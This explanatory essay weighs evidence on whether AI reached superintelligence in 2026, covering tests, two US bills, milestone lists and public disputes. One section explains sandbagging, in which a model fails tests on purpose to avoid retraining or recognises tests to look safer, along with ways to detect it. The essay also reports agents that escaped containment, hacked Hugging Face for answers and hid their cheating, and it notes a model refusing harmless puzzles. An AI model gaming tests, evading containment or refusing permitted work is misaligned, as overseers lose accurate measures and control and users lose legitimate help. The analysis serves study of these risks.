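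Hernández-Orallo criticizes SuperARC for using a fixed list of sequences, for not checking that each has only one reasonable continuation, and for treating shared human knowledge as contamination. He is not surprised that models given these sequences mostly reply with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

Printing the sequence as it stands is often the right answer. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so most will have no pattern worth finding unless they are chosen carefully. The top score of 1 belongs to the test designers' own method, which they also use to measure complexity, and they say that it excels by design.

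There is a reason to prefer sequences of zeros and ones. Models scored much higher when ordinary number sequences were included, probably because they remembered formulas for familiar ones. Whether that should count depends on the purpose of the test. A test of how well a system handles unfamiliar problems should exclude memorised knowledge as far as possible. But superintelligence also includes knowing a great deal and using it well, so a test for superintelligence that removes all shared knowledge leaves out part of what it is supposed to detect.

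### When a low score is misleading

A capable system can do badly on a test because the conditions do not suit it. In the pattern test, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer in 100 of its 213 attempts. Hernández-Orallo guesses that its safety filters flagged the cryptic sequences as attempts to get around its rules. When the model answered, it gave an average of 86% of the terms before its first mistake. Counting unanswered attempts as zero would lower this to about 45%. Neither figure fairly measures its ability, because the refusals were mostly on harder problems.

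For the main results, Hernández-Orallo used a version of Fable that passes refused requests to another model. This made refusals rare, but other models supplied about two-fifths of Fable's replies. GPT-5 nano reached its length limit before answering in 73 of its 213 attempts. The harness can affect results just as much, as it did when GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games.

A system can also deliberately do badly on a test, which people in AI safety call sandbagging. It might do this because someone instructed it to, or because it expects its developers to restrict or retrain it if it does well.

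To behave differently when it is being tested, a model has to recognise the test, which does not take much intelligence. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests, so that they ran cleanly in the laboratory and polluted far more on the road. A language model has many more clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy instructions or a question it has seen in training. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

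A model that deliberately underperforms is easy to catch if it does so clumsily. Someone who guesses the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions will usually get between 40 and 60 right. The chance of getting 20 or fewer is less than one in a billion, so a model with that score almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Failing 60-bit pattern problems but solving 120-bit ones would also be suspicious. Examiners can also train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises more than so little practice could explain.

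A superintelligence could probably avoid all these traps by deliberately making the mistakes a weaker system would make, much as a chess master can lose convincingly to a child. Examiners can therefore learn less from a system's failures alone as it becomes more capable.

As an illustration, suppose a system has a 50% chance of being superintelligent, and it fails a test that ordinary systems fail 95% of the time. If a superintelligence would fail only 1% of the time, the probability that the system is one drops to about 1%. If unsuitable conditions or deliberate mistakes would make a superintelligence fail 30% of the time, the probability drops only to 24%. To rule out superintelligence, the examiner therefore also needs evidence that the system had a fair chance and was trying.

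## Whether the signs are enough when taken together

Each of the five signs can appear in a system that is not superintelligent, and a superintelligence could lack several of them. Looking for them together should work better, but how much better depends on the rule for combining them. An examiner could require every sign, accept any one of them, or count how many a system has.

An invented example shows how much the results of these rules differ. Suppose each of five signs occurs in 90% of superintelligent systems and 10% of other systems. Suppose also that, within each group, having one sign doesn't change a system's chance of having another.

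| Rule | Superintelligent systems it misses | Other systems it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| All five signs | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one | 0.001% | 41% |

If each of the five signs appears independently in 90% of superintelligent systems, all five appear together in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of them, so requiring all five misses the other 41%. Requiring three of the five is far more accurate than requiring all five or just one, but only because the signs are independent. If they always occurred together, all three rules would classify every system the same way, and each would be wrong 10% of the time.

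One bill in the US Congress requires every sign on its list, as Chojecki's AAI-5 test does, while another bill requires at least one. Thompson's list of milestones is suited to counting how many a system has reached.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all of three characteristics:

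- It can work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making and learning.
- It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify or enhance itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", at great risk to humanity.

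The list leaves out new discoveries, so a system could qualify without ever having an original idea.

The words "match or exceed" mean that a system only as good as people would qualify, which is how most writers define AGI. The bill also doesn't specify which people. GPT-6 Astra is far better than the median adult at physics, mathematics and unfamiliar games, but Epoch AI would not have accepted its work from an employee. Nor does the bill list the domains or tasks. "Most" could mean just over half, so a list with plenty of programming would favour today's models.

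The third characteristic contains three hedges, since the AI need only *potentially* have a *capacity* to change itself in ways that *could plausibly* escape control. Almost any good coding agent would qualify, because it can edit software and its own harness is software. It is hard to think of a test result that would rule this potential out.

The bill's phrase "can easily be modified" sensibly prevents a company from avoiding the definition by releasing a model with no memory and selling the memory separately. Small changes to the software around a model can matter a great deal, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But the bill sets no limit on what counts as easy, and retraining a model for a month is routine for Anthropic but impossible for nearly everyone else.

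Whether the bill covers any present system depends mostly on what "human" means. On a literal reading, the best models of late 2026 have the third characteristic. They can also complete week-long tasks, but these are tidy programming projects, which are not quite "open-ended environments". A lawyer could argue that GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 already qualifies if "human" means the median adult, but Epoch's results are good evidence that neither does if it means a competent professional.

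Little would follow if one did, because the bill does not ban superintelligence. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they were superintelligent. Developers who refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would advise Congress on whether AI could become superintelligent and, if that seemed likely, propose options as drastic as nationalisation.

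In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomes the bill but regrets that companies would not have to disclose a system before training it or using it internally. Officials could request materials from a company that had started a training run, but they would have to know what to ask for. A company could therefore have a superintelligence for some time before any official examined it.

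### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, want to ban superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released in early September 2026, defines a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

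The bill they introduced on 23 September seems narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the first kind of system as one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also describes a system that exceeds human ability. If these paraphrases follow the bill's wording, a system that only matches human ability no longer qualifies.

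The power to disempower humanity is a measure of danger rather than intelligence. A system that could engineer and spread a deadly virus might have this power even if it were useless at law, music and mathematics. Nobody can test for the power directly without letting a system try to use it, so examiners would have to rely on partial tests, such as whether the system can design a virus or break into the computers that run a power grid.

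Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the broadest part of the bill bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more, which are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and for a system to modify its own functions.

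Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligent AI would probably cover systems that people already use. The opinion piece in Reason points out that the sponsors' press release credited today's models with two of the listed traits, hacking and automating research. Sanders also cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. If the clause on deception is as broad as Roll Call describes, it would also cover Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, partly by bluffing.

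The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The largest version of Llama 3, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold for the pause but below the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Officials can check computing power before a model exists, but it is not a sign of superintelligence.

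| | Hawley-Blumenthal | Sanders-Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | All three characteristics | Either broad ability or the power to disempower humanity; any precursor also triggers the ban |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, for testing | 10²⁵ operations or more, for the pause |
| Main effect | Testing and advice to Congress | A permanent ban and a temporary pause |
| Maximum or minimum penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison |
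| Present systems | Arguable | Probably many, through the precursors |

Neither bill is law. The Senate referred the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to its commerce committee, and Cappelletti reports that the Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Both lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. Such a law would depend on a single sign, and according to Reason, the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

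### Thompson's 50 milestones

Thompson defines AGI as a machine at the level of the median human and ASI as one at the level of an expert "in practically any field". His standard for ASI is well below Bostrom's, because a machine could match an ordinary cardiologist, tax lawyer and structural engineer without being far better than any of them. Such a machine would still be extraordinary, since no person has all three kinds of expertise.

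His checklist has 50 items. Some describe abilities that bear on the definition, such as resolving a major mathematical conjecture or making a first new discovery. Others go far beyond it, such as item 49, faster-than-light travel. If that is physically impossible, as it may be, no system could complete the list, however intelligent.

All eleven items in the second phase, on government and the economy, depend on politics, markets or public behaviour. They include a company run by AI reaching a valuation of $1 billion, a country with the equivalent of a universal basic income, and a country governed mainly by AI. A parliament could introduce a basic income without help from AI, and a superintelligence might exist for decades in a country whose voters refused to let it govern. Item 39 requires a ban on human driving, so it also depends on legislators as well as on the quality of self-driving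 cars.

A tally of the signs would count some achievements twice. A company that reached a valuation of $1 trillion would already have passed $1 billion, and a billion robots in homes would include the first million. There are at least seven such pairs. Even signs that look separate can have the same cause. If people trusted AI much more than they do now, it might teach more children, perform more operations and run more companies without becoming any more intelligent.

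Thompson's log of recent events is more useful than a count because he describes what each system did and what people contributed. He also records mistakes, such as the Maya site, which he marked as withdrawn. But he stopped tracking mathematical achievements there in May 2026, so anyone who relied on the log would miss some of the year's strongest evidence.

### Criteria for a good definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes five criteria for definitions of AGI, which apply just as well to superintelligence. A definition should lead to a clear test, require breadth, state its position on autonomy, name a comparison group and keep a stable meaning over time. It gets a rating of low, partial or high on each criterion but no overall score, because an average could hide a fatal weakness. The three definitions rate roughly as follows on these criteria.

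| Criterion | Hawley-Blumenthal | Sanders-Casar | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear test | Partial: no set tasks or pass mark | Low: nobody can safely test the power to disempower humanity | Partial: a valuation is clear, but "environment optimized" is not |
| Breadth | Partial: "most domains", but no list | Low: one dangerous ability is enough | Partial: "practically any field", but no list |
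| Autonomy | Partial: requires long independent work, but not independent goals | Low: unclear whether broad ability must include acting alone | Low: only some individual items mention it |
| Comparison group | Low: "human" | Low: "human" | Partial: "expert human" |
| Stability | Partial: Congress controls the wording, but human performance changes | Partial: the same | Low: he changed what the log covers partway through |

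The low ratings for comparison groups matter most, because the comparison group determines whether the first definition covers today's models. The paper gives the same rating, for the same reason, to the popular idea that AI becomes AGI once it matches or exceeds humans. Congress could fix this in one line by specifying a percentile of skilled adults, as Morris and colleagues did.

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who decides whether a system meets it, who can change it, and who gains from a particular verdict. Thompson writes, marks and revises his own checklist. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a government department with a board of outside experts would enforce the ban. That is more independent, although a department meant to prevent superintelligence might be inclined to find it where it doesn't exist.

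These criteria are for definitions that have to settle disputes. The paper accepts that a definition meant to trigger early protection can reasonably allow more false alarms, which is the best defence of the Sanders-Casar bill. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous system would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly banning a harmless one should favour a ban whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. The precursors make sense on that view, because proof of superintelligence could come too late.

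However, false alarms could have serious consequences under this bill. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, so a researcher could face prison over the meaning of "greatly accelerate". The looser of the two definitions can lead to prison, while the stricter one leads mainly to testing and advice. A law could use a broad definition for starting an investigation and require a much more exact one for criminal charges.

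### A company that passes and a superintelligence that fails

Even a well-drafted test that required every sign could wrongly classify a system as superintelligent. A research company of 500 AI agents, each as good as a competent human scientist and no faster, would show all five signs if the agents did professional work, learned quickly by sharing notes, ran projects for months, improved the software of their own successors and occasionally solved an open problem, as good laboratories do. Yet it would achieve no more than a good company of 500 people, and Bostrom did not count such companies as superintelligent.

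It is also far below DeepMind's threshold. Matching 20,000 experts at ten times their speed would take 200,000 such agents even if they cooperated perfectly, which is 400 times as many as the company has. The owners might reach that number by buying more chips, so the company could be close to superintelligence. But the signs would look much the same before and after the purchase, because they show whether an ability is present, not how far it exceeds what people can do.

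A superintelligence could also lack some of the signs. Suppose its makers keep it on an isolated computer, fix its parameters and let it answer one question at a time. Its answers are better than any research field could produce, but it never works alone for long and never improves itself.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might still cover this system because its wording is loose. If the system's makers could connect it to a harness in an afternoon, it "can easily be modified" to work alone, and it could potentially improve itself once it had access to its own code. An examiner who looked only at what the system had done would miss this. But if the makers had etched the model permanently into a chip, it might be hard to modify, and the bill could fail to cover it even if it were better than everyone at everything else.

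Weighing evidence works better here than a fixed rule because the likelihood ratio can account for the circumstances. Suppose that 90% of superintelligent systems and 18% of others can work alone for months when given the chance. If a system has had the chance and failed, the ratio is 10% divided by 82%, which cuts the odds of superintelligence to about an eighth of what they were. If it has never had the chance, it could not have shown this ability whether or not it was superintelligent, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

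### When several signs have one cause

One mistake in weighing signs together is to multiply their likelihood ratios as if the signs were independent. Suppose the odds that a system is superintelligent start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and it then shows four signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 5.

| Signs seen | Odds if independent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 5 to 9 | 36% |
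| Two | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| Three | 125 to 9 | 93% |
| Four | 625 to 9 | 99% |

Four fairly modest signs of superintelligence might all reflect exceptional skill at checkable tasks, meaning tasks where a computer or an answer key can confirm success. A system with that skill might prove theorems, finish long programming projects, learn puzzle games and speed up AI research, even if it were poor at everything else. Together, the four signs could therefore make superintelligence seem almost certain when the system has only that skill.

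In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 are superintelligent. Each sign occurs in 90 of those 100 (90%) and in 162 of the other 900 (18%), a ratio of 5. But 90 of the ordinary systems are very good at checkable tasks and show all four signs, while the other 810 show only scattered signs. Among the superintelligent systems, 80 show all four, so the ratio for the whole set is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Of the 170 systems with all four signs, 80 are superintelligent, which gives odds of 8 to 9, or a probability of 47%.

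Each sign on its own is as strong in this example as in the table. The first multiplies the odds by 5, but the other three together multiply them by only 1.6, when independent signs would have multiplied them by 125, because once an examiner has seen one sign, the others are much less surprising. A doctor has the same problem with a patient who is hot, flushed and sweating, because a hot day could cause all three.

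The real signs of 2026 seem to share a cause of this kind. The proofs, METR's programming tasks, the ARC-AGI-3 games and the speed-up at Anthropic all involve well-specified work, and models did much worse at designing tests and judging research proposals. Nobody has measured the joint ratio of these signs, but it must be well below the product of their separate ratios.

Successes in many fields do not automatically solve this. Thompson's log for October 2026 includes a case in which researchers used language models to find German regulations that may be void. The models were checking a formal rule, that every regulation must cite its exact legal basis, which takes less legal skill than the result might suggest. In the same month, a software engineer with no training in astronomy used Claude to find a possible planet in telescope data, and published the times when its star should next dim.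 Although law and astronomy are very different, in both cases the AI searched a large body of records for something that people could then check.

Two signs can also be stronger evidence together than they seem separately, if having one makes a system less likely to have the other. When AI consisted of specialised programs, a program that excelled at chess was less likely to be any good at predicting protein structures. A single system that excelled at both would have been far more surprising than the two separate results suggested. General-purpose models have made such combinations common, so the same pair of abilities is much weaker evidence now.

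The best next sign to look for is therefore one that skill at checkable tasks would not explain. In the example with 1,000 systems, one independent sign with a ratio of 5 would raise the probability from 47% to 82%, whereas the last three of the four signs together raised it only from 36% to 47%. Choosing research projects that turn out better than the experts' choices would be such a sign. Testing for it would be slow and expensive, but success would raise the probability more than proving another hundred theorems would.

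## The 2026 dispute over whether superintelligence has arrived

In July 2026 several leading figures in AI said that the singularity or superhuman intelligence had arrived. According to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Elon Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post on X about recent advances in AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI also said that month that "superhuman intelligence is here".

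The September announcements were about AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote, "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or standard of evidence.

### Three claims in one word

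People who say that superintelligence or the singularity is here may mean any of three things:

- AI is smarter than most people in some sense.
- AI is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.
- AI has passed a point beyond which nobody can predict its progress.

GPT-6 Astra far outdoes the average adult at physics and mathematics, so the best models are certainly smarter than most people in some sense. That is a low bar, since even pocket calculators are superhuman within a narrow range, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google notes in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Achiam was right if he meant only that AI is superhuman at some things, but not if he meant superintelligence, because Astra, a stronger model released two months later, still could not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees.

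Unpredictability is closest to the original meaning of "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) traces the word to a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a point after which human life could not go on as before. Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence would cause this break, so a singularity in his sense requires superhuman intelligence.

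Altman describes a much milder version in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, in which the change is gradual and each new ability soon becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that people could then treat every advance as another sign that the change has begun, which would make that claim almost impossible to disprove.

AI progress has surprised people. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner guest asking whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He woke the next morning to news of one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If a proof had been equally likely every week, with an average wait of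 nine years, the chance of one in any given week would have been about 1 in 470.

The forecasters were probably too cautious, as Cotra was about METR's time horizons. But people can correct for repeated errors in the same direction, so such errors do not show that progress is unpredictable.

### Marcus, Seth and Bostrom reply

Gary Marcus answered Altman and Musk soon after the podcast in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He argues that the singularity has not arrived in any of several senses of the word. Technology has not escaped human control, he says, because people can still switch AI off. Nor have humans merged with computers, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted they would do. Marcus calls it "laughable" to suggest that AI has gone far beyond every human expert, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. He thinks superintelligence is possible but unlikely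 this decade.

His point about control is a good answer to the claim that AI is unstoppable, but it has little bearing on how intelligent AI is, because a superintelligence on an isolated computer might be easy to switch off.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected later that summer that AI lacks breadth. "The singularity has got to be good at everything and change everything," he told Live Science. He granted that AI was very good at coding and mathematical proofs, but thought it was still poor at common sense and at acting in the real world. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI is superintelligent, because Bostrom's definition requires the same breadth. It is a weaker reply to the claim that progress has become unpredictable, because a system that was superhuman only at AI research might be enough to make progress unpredictable.

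Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, said that AI was showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lacked the important ability to keep learning. He compared it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Some of the sceptics' evidence is already out of date. Live Science contrasted the best model's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with human scores close to 100%. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had more than doubled the earlier model's score in ARC Prize's tests, and the average person would probably score far below 100%. The University of Sydney's statement on 31 July that AI could not make itself smarter also needs qualifying. METR has since found that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though people still run that research.

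The Riemann proof in November did not change Marcus's mind. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to Deep Blue's chess victory, a brute-force success that did not carry over to much else. Ten days later, Claude solved the invariant subspace problem in five pages, which was much harder to describe as brute force. His other objection, that few fields allow an AI's work to be checked the way mathematics does, has held up better.

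Marcus also argues that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed Alpöge's guidance. That standard is too high for AGI, because hardly any human could have proved the hypothesis even with expert guidance. His argument is a fairer objection to calling Claude superintelligent.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In his reply to Altman and Musk, Marcus wrote that current AI could do no more than two of the ten tasks in a bet he had made. The bet was with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and the two published its terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027.

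A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. Ten completely separate systems would not count, although developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task. An AI need not have already done a task, as long as the judges think it could with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Physical tasks are excluded.

| Task | What counts as success | Evidence by December 2026 |
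|---|---|---|
| Understand a new film | Follow the twists, know when to laugh, explain the characters' motives and summarise the film without spoilers or inventions | No proper test |
| Understand a new novel | Answer questions reliably, including about things the text only implies | No proper test |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Match the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries, with no obvious inventions | No proper test |
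| Learn a new video game | Pick up the basics of almost any game within minutes or hours, then solve original puzzles in it | Partial: top scores on ARC-AGI-3's small games, but in July agents could not playtest a real-time game |
| Write legal briefs | Argue cogently and persuasively without inventing cases | No proper test |
| Write software | Reliably produce over 10,000 lines without bugs from a plain description or a non-expert's requests, and not just by joining existing libraries | Partial: agents have built a compiler and a prototype operating system, but nobody has shown that either is free of bugs |
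| Write books | Reach Pulitzer standard in fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help | No proper test |
| Write screenplays | Reach Oscar standard with little or no human help | No proper test |
| Make scientific discoveries | Reach Nobel standard and change a field's basic assumptions, with little or no human help | Partial: AI has helped to solve famous mathematical problems, but the human share is unclear |
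| Formalise proofs | Put the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into a form a computer can check, with no failures | Strong: Claude has formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody has run the 20-paper test |

Nobody has properly tested six of the ten tasks, so any overall count is partly a guess, including Marcus's "no more than two". He did not say which two he meant. The evidence on games and formal proofs has become much stronger since then. But Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight tasks, so if it cannot write prize-standard books or screenplays, it will have to do all the others.

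The artistic tasks will be the hardest to judge. Critics could rate AI manuscripts alongside those of human prizewinners without knowing who wrote which, but they often disagree about human books too.

Brundage staked $20,000 on the bet and Marcus staked $2,000. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charity. The uneven stakes therefore don't necessarily mean that Brundage is very confident, though in an ordinary bet they would suit him only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. In an early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance.

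Marcus and Brundage agreed that doing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Marcus and Brundage themselves describe four of them as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. Nobody alive could do all ten, so an AI could fail most of them and still be as capable as a typical person.

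The list works better for ruling out superintelligence, because a superintelligent system should be able to do nearly all ten.

### Interests on both sides

Several of the people announcing AGI or the singularity profit from excitement about AI. Huang's post also promised 400,000 more AI chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). It was his second such declaration of the year, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026) says he sounded both times as if he was trying to sell chips. Altman and Musk run companies that need investors to pay for very expensive computing.

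OpenAI can also now use the word "AGI" more freely. Its agreement with Microsoft once had terms that depended on reaching AGI, but a fixed period has replaced them, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was officially declaring AGI, he said the term was now more of a spiritual concept.

Musk made an earlier guess, in 2024, that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to assess.

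The critics have reputations to protect too. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk's forecast of AGI, and Marcus later offered to bet against Musk's 2024 forecast. Marcus has also campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds explicit symbolic models of the world. When Astra built such models on ARC-AGI-3, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He would find it awkward to admit that systems built largely on methods he has criticised had reached AGI.

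None of this shows that anyone is wrong. If Huang would say that AGI had arrived whether or not it had, his statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's mind in either direction. Any test results he might point to are separate evidence.

Statements against the speaker's interests, such as Marcus's praise for the Riemann proof, are more informative. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, which could reduce the company's sales. But such a warning can also help OpenAI by making its product sound powerful.

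### Why people may disagree even afterwards

Vinge expected to see machines take over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas become commonplace faster, as signs that the singularity was approaching. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Marcus points to companies that cut staff because of AI and are now rehiring. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. But it also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected.

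As for ideas, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people "thought you were a nutcase" for discussing real thinking machines. Chief executives now announce such machines. But ordinary progress in AI could produce both symptoms, so they are weak evidence that a superintelligence is close.

Vinge thought the event that set off the change would probably surprise even the researchers. He imagined one of them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In that case, nobody would have decided beforehand what to measure, and people would have to work out later what had happened. Bostrom made a similar point with the example of a black hole, where someone who falls past the event horizon can never return but notices nothing different at that moment.

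Seth argues that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, because an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. Feeling that a turning point has arrived is therefore not evidence that it has. For example, if an ability grows tenfold each year and today's level is 1, last year's was 0.1 and next year's will be 10. A year from now, the three figures will be 1, 10 and 100, and a chart rescaled to fit them will have the same shape.

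This addresses arguments based on a steep curve, but not evidence that the growth rate itself is rising. An exponential curve has a constant doubling time, whereas the doubling time of METR's time horizons has roughly halved, which is evidence of acceleration.

Hindsight may not settle the question either, because AGI pioneers disagree about what "general intelligence" means. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, several years ago. Joscha Bach says even today's models do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

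Even a specific prediction can be hard to score. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this was clearly wrong, but when she checked, the answer was more ambiguous than she had assumed (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event before AGI will convince everyone that AGI is close. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley filled a room with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% reacted when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made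 them cough.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people were afraid of looking foolish. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that signs of AGI would be like smoke, "always going to be arguable".

Experts may not recognise the signs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

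The events of 2026 mostly support the prediction that there would be no agreed sign. Yudkowsky says the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. The proof was certainly correct, but he compared it to a private company enriching uranium, while Marcus compared it to a chess program. Yudkowsky allowed that a running AGI might be an unmistakable sign. Even this may have been too optimistic, since Brockman and Marcus could both examine GPT-6 Astra and still disagree about whether it was an AGI.

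He predicted people's reactions less accurately. He expected that a Hollywood film would set off any general panic, and that the panic would focus on relatively trivial dangers and have little to do with real progress. In 2026 a real incident, the attack on Hugging Face, alarmed people who feared advanced AI. Sanders cited it in support of the ban he and Casar proposed. They did not wait for an agreed alarm, and the danger they had in mind was serious.

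But Congress has not passed their bill or the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Party politics is part of the reason, so the lack of a law only weakly supports Yudkowsky's view. Still, individual politicians can act on a sign that others dispute, while a law needs a majority, which is much closer to the shared agreement he thought no sign would produce.
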